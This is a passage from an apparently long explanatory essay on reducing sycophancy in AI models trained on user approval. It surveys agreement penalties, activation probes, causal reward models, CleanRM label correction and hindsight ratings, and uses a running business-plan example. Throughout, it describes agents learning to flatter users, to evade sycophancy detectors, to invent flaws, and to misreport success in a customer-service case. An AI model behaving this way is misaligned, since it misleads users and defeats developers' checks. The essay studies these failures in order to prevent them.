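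We don't know which of these is closer to what happens in real products. The papers by Schnabel, Joachims, Swaminathan and their colleagues concern ratings, rankings and classification. The ImplicitRM experiments measured how accurately reward models predicted ratings and how safely chatbots behaved. None of them measured sycophancy. The abstracts of the observational CausalRM paper and of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's paper don't mention it either. A developer could test the effect by training two agents on the same log, one with propensity weights and one without, and comparing how often each confirms a founder's mistaken assumptions.

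## Correcting for what approval fails to measure

Inverse propensity weighting recovers only approval, so a developer who cares about whether users benefit has to make agreement less rewarding or find separate evidence of benefit. Williams and colleagues tried filtering out bad conversations and adding safety data, but neither removes the reward for pleasing users.

### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty *λ* from the reward whenever a response endorses a user's false belief:

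corrected reward = *r*(*y*) - *λ* × *A*(*y*).

*A* is 1 if the response endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

*λ* = (1/*β*) × ln(*m*₁/*m*₀),

or zero if that number is negative. As before, *m*₁ is the average weight e^(*βr*) of the agreeing responses and *m*₀ is the average weight of the rest.

In the business-plan example, flattering reviews endorse the three-year assumption and score 0.7, while candid ones score 0.5. The ratio of the weights is e^(0.2*β), so the penalty *λ* is 0.2 for any *β*. With the penalty, both reviews score 0.5 and flattery stays at its base rate of 30%. Without it, training at *β* = 10 would have raised flattery to 76% and lowered the share of founders who benefit from 65% to 42%.

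The penalty only cancels the advantage that flattery had in training, so flattery doesn't fall to zero. The original agent already flattered 30% of founders, and the corrected reward doesn't discourage that. A penalty of 0.4 would reduce flattery to about 5% at *β* = 10, but it would also do more damage wherever the developer applied it by mistake.

Shapira and colleagues prove that, among policies that don't increase agreement, theirs is the closest to the one that training without the penalty would produce. The agent can still learn which candid reviews founders find clearest, because the penalty treats all candid reviews alike.

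The right penalty is harder to find when some flattering reviews earn more reward than others. In the earlier example, 90% of flattering reviews were mild and 10% were extravagant. Flattery earned slightly less reward than candour on average, yet training at *β* = 1 made flattery more common. A developer who compared only the averages would have added no penalty, but the formula gives one of about 0.30.

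Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training. Applying it requires knowing whether the user's belief is false and whether the response endorses that belief, and approval labels don't contain either piece of information. Endorsement can be subtle, as when a review bases its forecasts on the three-year figure without commenting on it.

Suppose a detector catches 80% of flattering reviews and never flags a candid one. The flattering reviews it catches earn 0.5 after the penalty, but those it misses still earn 0.7. At *β* = 10, flattery rises from 30% to 49%, and the share of flattering reviews that escape detection rises from 20% to 65%. A second round with the same rewards would raise flattery to 83%. Training favours the kind of flattery the detector misses, which makes the detector less accurate, so the developer would have to keep updating it with new examples.

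### Detecting agreement inside a reward model

Papadatos and Freedman ran an early test of such a penalty in 2024. Their detector was a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). They trained the probe on the activations of a reward model reading responses labelled as sycophantic or not, then subtracted a multiple of the probe's score from the reward. They set the multiple so that the penalty varied about three-quarters as much as the reward.

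They tested the penalty on comments about 300 poems, again selecting the best of up to 32 comments. Selecting with UltraRM alone had increased sycophancy, but selecting with the penalty added reduced it.

This shows that a reward model's activations can contain a usable signal of sycophancy. But choosing among 32 comments is fairly mild optimisation, and a model trained with reinforcement learning could learn more ways to evade the probe. Papadatos and Freedman note that probes can be brittle. Their method also requires access to the reward model's activations, which outsiders often don't have.

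The poems also couldn't show whether the penalty suppressed agreement with users who were right. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested how five reward models responded to users who suggested right or wrong answers. It kept only questions on which a model scored the correct answer highest when the user expressed no opinion. On these questions, the models favoured a wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time when the user suggested it, and favoured the correct answer 60% to 99.6% of the time when the user suggested that instead.

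The researchers then tried to remove the tendency to agree. They calculated the average difference in activations between contrasting examples and removed that component from each response's activations before the model scored it. This technique reduced biases related to length and expressions of uncertainty without much loss of accuracy, but it could not reduce support for users' wrong answers without also reducing support for right ones or causing other problems.

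We would expect that if users are usually right, because agreeing with them is then a sign that an answer is correct. If the founder correctly says that the plan loses money without the three-year assumption, the agent should agree, but a penalty for all agreement would push it to dispute the calculation.

Training can instead score agreement and accuracy separately. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) divides the reward into five parts, including one for factual correctness, one for suppressing agreement and one for resisting pressure. Its training data pair a pressure-free version of each question with versions in which the user invokes different levels of authority. This rewards the model for keeping a correct answer when challenged, but someone has to supply the correct answers, which is difficult for business forecasts.

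### Causal reward models

Causal reward models are designed to ignore features that merely accompany good responses in the training data. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requires the developer to name the feature. While the reward model learns from preferences, an added penalty pushes it to give similar scores to responses with and without that feature.

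To test this on sycophancy, the researchers added "Yes, you are right." to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones. They then trained chatbots with different reward models and generated 50 responses to each test question. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase on 92.67% of questions. One causal reward model reduced the figure to 62.64%, and another that compared preferred and rejected responses separately reduced it to 19.78%.

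The separate comparison probably worked better because the phrase did accompany better answers. Suppose every good answer should score 1 and every bad one 0. Responses with the phrase would then average 0.8 and the others 0.2, even if the phrase had no effect on the reward model's scores. Forcing these averages to be equal would penalise a correct reward model, while comparing good answers only with other good answers avoids this problem.

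However, the users in this test always suggested the correct answer, so "Yes, you are right" was true. The experiment shows that the method can remove a stock phrase, but not that it stops a model from endorsing false beliefs.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* trains a reward model without requiring the developer to name the unwanted feature. It splits the model's internal representation of a response into two parts and predicts the reward from only one. It also trains a second predictor to recover the reward from the other part, and adjusts the split to make that predictor fail. Information that helps predict people's preferences should therefore end up in the part that determines the reward.

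Its test of sycophancy also used a fixed phrase, "Sure, here is the response:", which the researchers attached mostly to preferred responses in training, but equally often to preferred and rejected responses in testing. The method's accuracy on the main test sets was 1.7 percentage points lower than when it was trained on unaltered data, compared with 11.4 points lower for a standard reward model. But the phrase doesn't express agreement with anything the user has said.

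If founders approve of a review because it flatters them, flattery is a real cause of their approval. Even with a better test, a method that keeps whatever causes approval should therefore keep flattery. Naming agreement as an unwanted feature avoids this, but the method must then distinguish warranted from unwarranted agreement.

Simple features of style are easier to handle, because software can count them without knowing whether the user is right. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) suppresses the influence of length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the question.

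*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* brings in outside information by having a language model list the qualities that matter for each request. It then creates pairs of responses that differ in those qualities, along with pairs that differ mainly in irrelevant ways, which it treats as ties. The method improved average accuracy on a general test of reward models by up to 5.3%. For a business plan, the list might include checking the assumptions about customers, but the method depends on the language model including that check and not making the same mistake as the founder.

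### Correcting labels with a few trusted ones

A developer who can measure benefit in a small number of cases can use those cases to estimate how often the other labels mislead. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with two error rates for each response. *μ* is the probability that the feedback is negative when the true label is positive, and *ν* is the probability that it is positive when the true label is negative.

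If the true label is benefit, *μ* is the chance that a review displeases a founder it helps, and *ν* is the chance that it pleases a founder it doesn't help. CleanRM effectively replaces each observed label *r*, which is 1 or 0, with

corrected label = (*r* - *ν*) / (1 - *μ* - *ν*).

Suppose candid reviews please only founders who benefit, and flattering reviews please every founder who benefits and some who don't. Of 800 founders who benefit from a candid review, 300 are displeased, so *μ* is 37.5% and *ν* is 0. Of 700 founders who don't benefit from a flattering review, 400 are pleased, so *μ* is 0 and *ν* is about 57%.

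| Review | Founder's reaction | Share of founders | Observed label | Corrected label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | Pleased | 50% | 1 | 1.60 |
| Candid | Displeased | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Flattering | Pleased | 70% | 1 | 1.00 |
| Flattering | Displeased | 30% | 0 | -1.33 |

The corrected labels average 0.8 for candid reviews and 0.3 for flattering ones, which are the true rates of benefit. Training on them at *β* = 10 would reduce flattery from 30% to about 0.3%. An agreement penalty that only cancels flattery's advantage would leave the flattery rate at 30%.

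This works only if the trusted labels record benefit. If the developer obtained them by carefully asking founders whether they were pleased, both estimated error rates would be zero, and the corrected averages would equal the approval rates, 0.5 and 0.7. The trusted labels would have to come from something like an analyst's check of the plan or the business's later results.

CleanRM trains a small network to estimate the error rates from each response, adjusting the estimates until the corrected labels resemble the trusted labels of similar responses. The trusted examples therefore must include the situations where approval misleads. For example, trusted labels for spreadsheet formulas would help little in correcting the labels for reviews of business plans.

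The method also assumes that *μ* + *ν* is less than 1, so a response must be more likely to please people it helps than people it doesn't. Flattery could violate this assumption. If a flattering review pleased 60% of the founders it helped and 74% of those it misled, *μ* would be 0.40 and *ν* would be 0.74. Overall approval would still be 70%, but CleanRM could not represent those error rates. When the sum is just below 1, the correction is possible but very sensitive to small mistakes.

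Pan and colleagues tested the method on three datasets of rated responses. They kept 5% of the training labels as trusted and flipped some of the others, with a different probability for each response. The table shows how well the resulting reward models predicted the original ratings, measured by R-squared.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | -0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
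| Best other method | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

The HelpSteer result fell from 0.343 to 0.100 when one error rate was used for all responses instead of a separate estimate for each. This supports the idea that feedback is much less reliable for some responses than for others. A chatbot trained with CleanRM's rewards scored 0.794 on a safety test, compared with 0.665 for one trained without the correction.

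These tests did not measure sycophancy, and their trusted labels were ratings of helpfulness, overall quality or harm rather than later outcomes. The main comparison also omits a reward model trained only on the trusted 5%, so it doesn't show how much the unreliable labels added. That baseline would be important to a developer with a few thousand checked business plans.

### Ratings after people learn the outcome

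Approval can measure benefit better if people give it after they learn the outcome. Liang and colleagues, who built the shopping simulation in *RLHS*, also tested this with 200 people. Participants asked a chatbot about products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return their purchase.

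One chatbot had learned from ratings that simulated customers gave before they knew the outcome. The other had learned from ratings they gave afterwards.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Participants' rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit score | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

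Before learning the outcome, participants rated the two chatbots almost equally. An A/B test that relied on those ratings would have found no meaningful difference, even though one chatbot was leading people to buy unsuitable products. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with benefit only for the other chatbot.

The purchases weren't real, and showing participants the outcome just before their second rating probably encouraged them to focus on it. But the benefit score, which did not depend on their ratings, also favoured the chatbot trained on the later ratings.

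During training, a language model simulated what the customer would buy and what would happen next, so training didn't have to wait for real outcomes. The simulated customer then rated the conversation. Liang and colleagues argue that this can help even if the simulation is inaccurate, as long as the chatbot's claims can't influence the simulated outcome. A chatbot then gains nothing by falsely promising 8K resolution, because the television still lacks it.

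In the shopping task, the simulation could use a table of each product's true features. A simulation of the meal-delivery business would need an accurate figure for how long customers usually stay. If it used the founder's figure of three years instead, the business would appear to succeed, and the simulated founder would reward the flattering review.

The effect on sycophancy outside the shopping task was small. On a separate benchmark where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate ratings scored 0.700, and the model trained on later ratings scored 0.667. Showing people outcomes seems to reduce false claims about products much more than it reduces agreement in general.

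*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), a study of people's own use of language models, also reports that participants frequently revised their first ratings after acting on a response, especially their ratings of accuracy and relevance. A survey a week or a month later could capture such changes, but the founder may need years to learn how long customers stay. An earlier measure, such as how many customers remain after three months, could be misleading if the first customers were the founder's friends.

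### Other evidence of benefit

When a question has a known answer, checking the agent's response is the most direct way to tell whether it is right. Software can run code, recalculate a budget or compare a claim with a trusted source. But these checks cover only part of most advice, and an agent can learn to satisfy them too literally. For example, an agent rewarded for every flaw it finds in a plan may start inventing flaws, so the plans used to test it should include sound ones that deserve praise.

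Task success works similarly for agents that take actions. In Kongsilp's customer-service test, the customer was grateful, but checking the company's database would have shown that the flights were still booked. The developer needs a record of both what the user asked for and what the agent did, since an agent might successfully cancel the wrong flight.

Independent raters can judge advice that software can't check, and Shapira and colleagues conjecture that they may be less inclined than founders to reward agreement. A developer could improve their judgements by hiding the founder's reaction from them and choosing raters who know the industry. But experts are expensive and can share the founder's misconceptions. Language models would be cheaper, though their ratings can also be biased towards agreement.

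A developer can combine one of these measures with approval:

reward = *w* × approval + (1 - *w*) × measured benefit.

Flattery scores 0.2 higher than candour on approval, and candour scores 0.5 higher on benefit. If the measure of benefit is accurate, candour earns the higher reward as long as approval has less than about 71% of the weight. If the measure detects only a tenth of the difference in benefit, candour's lead there shrinks to 0.05, and approval must have less than 20% of the weight. The right weight therefore depends on how well the developer can measure benefit, so a weight that is safe for code may be unsafe for business advice.

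### Where approval is still useful

A developer can use approval to find failures or adjust tone, rather than as a reward for everything in a response. These uses give an agent less reason to flatter.

| Use of approval | Extra data needed | Main way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Find conversations to investigate | Judgements by reviewers or automated checks | It misses bad advice that pleased the user |
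| Choose between tones | A check that each version makes the same points | A gentler version hides or weakens a warning |
| Reward content | A measure of benefit, unless the user can judge the result directly | The agent learns to say what the user wants to hear |

Inferred approval is safest when used to find failures, because a complaint only leads to an investigation. If the founder replies, "You've missed the point of the idea", a reviewer can check whether the agent misunderstood the plan or criticised it accurately, and only the reviewer's conclusion affects training.

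But complaints don't reliably reveal flattery. Under the CleanRM example's assumptions about how approval and benefit overlap, investigating every displeased founder would find all 200 failures among 1,000 candid reviews, but only 300 of the 700 failures among 1,000 flattering ones. Reviewers should therefore also read a random sample of conversations with pleased users. In the example, more than half of the flattering reviews that pleased founders would be failures.

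Approval is also reasonable evidence about tone, because users know whether they found a reply cold or confusing. The agent could write several versions of a candid review, discard any that omit the problem with the three-year assumption, and learn from founders' reactions to the rest. It would also have to discard versions that understate the problem. A founder who reads only that "three years may be slightly ambitious" won't learn that the business loses money unless customers stay that long.

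Rewarding content for user approval makes sense when the user is the authority on what counts as a good result, such as which of two logos they prefer, or can quickly see whether the result works. For business, medical or relationship advice, a developer should not do this without separate evidence that the advice benefits the user.

### A controlled comparison

A company could compare these uses by training four copies of the same agent and randomly assigning founders to them.

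| Agent | Training |
|---|---|
| Control | Reviewers judge randomly chosen conversations, and approval has no effect |
| Failure finding | Reviewers judge some random conversations and some with complaints |
| Tone | As for the control, but approval also chooses between versions that make the same points |
| Content | As for the control, but approval also rewards whole responses |

All four agents should get the same number of reviewers' judgements. Otherwise, the failure-finding agent might do better only because it had more information about benefit. Complaints would make its reviewed conversations unrepresentative, but inverse propensity weighting could correct for this because the company would set each conversation's probability of being reviewed.

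Training should run for several rounds, so that small changes can accumulate. After each round, new founders would submit plans to the agents. Some plans would contain flaws that independent analysts had already identified, and others would be sound. The company would record each founder's immediate reaction and ask for another a month later.

Analysts who didn't know which agent a founder had used would measure benefit by checking whether the founder's revised plan fixed the flaw without introducing new ones. They would also count how often each agent endorsed false assumptions and how often it disputed correct ones, since an agent that opposed everyone would score well only on the first count. The company should report results separately for founders who seem anxious or dependent on the agent.

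With about 1,500 founders per agent, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in benefit from 65% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the same fall within a subgroup of founders would require a larger overall sample.

If the tone agent pleased more founders than the control and helped as many, that would support using approval for tone. If the content agent pleased even more founders but helped fewer, the company would have direct evidence that rewarding content for approval had made the agent's advice worse.
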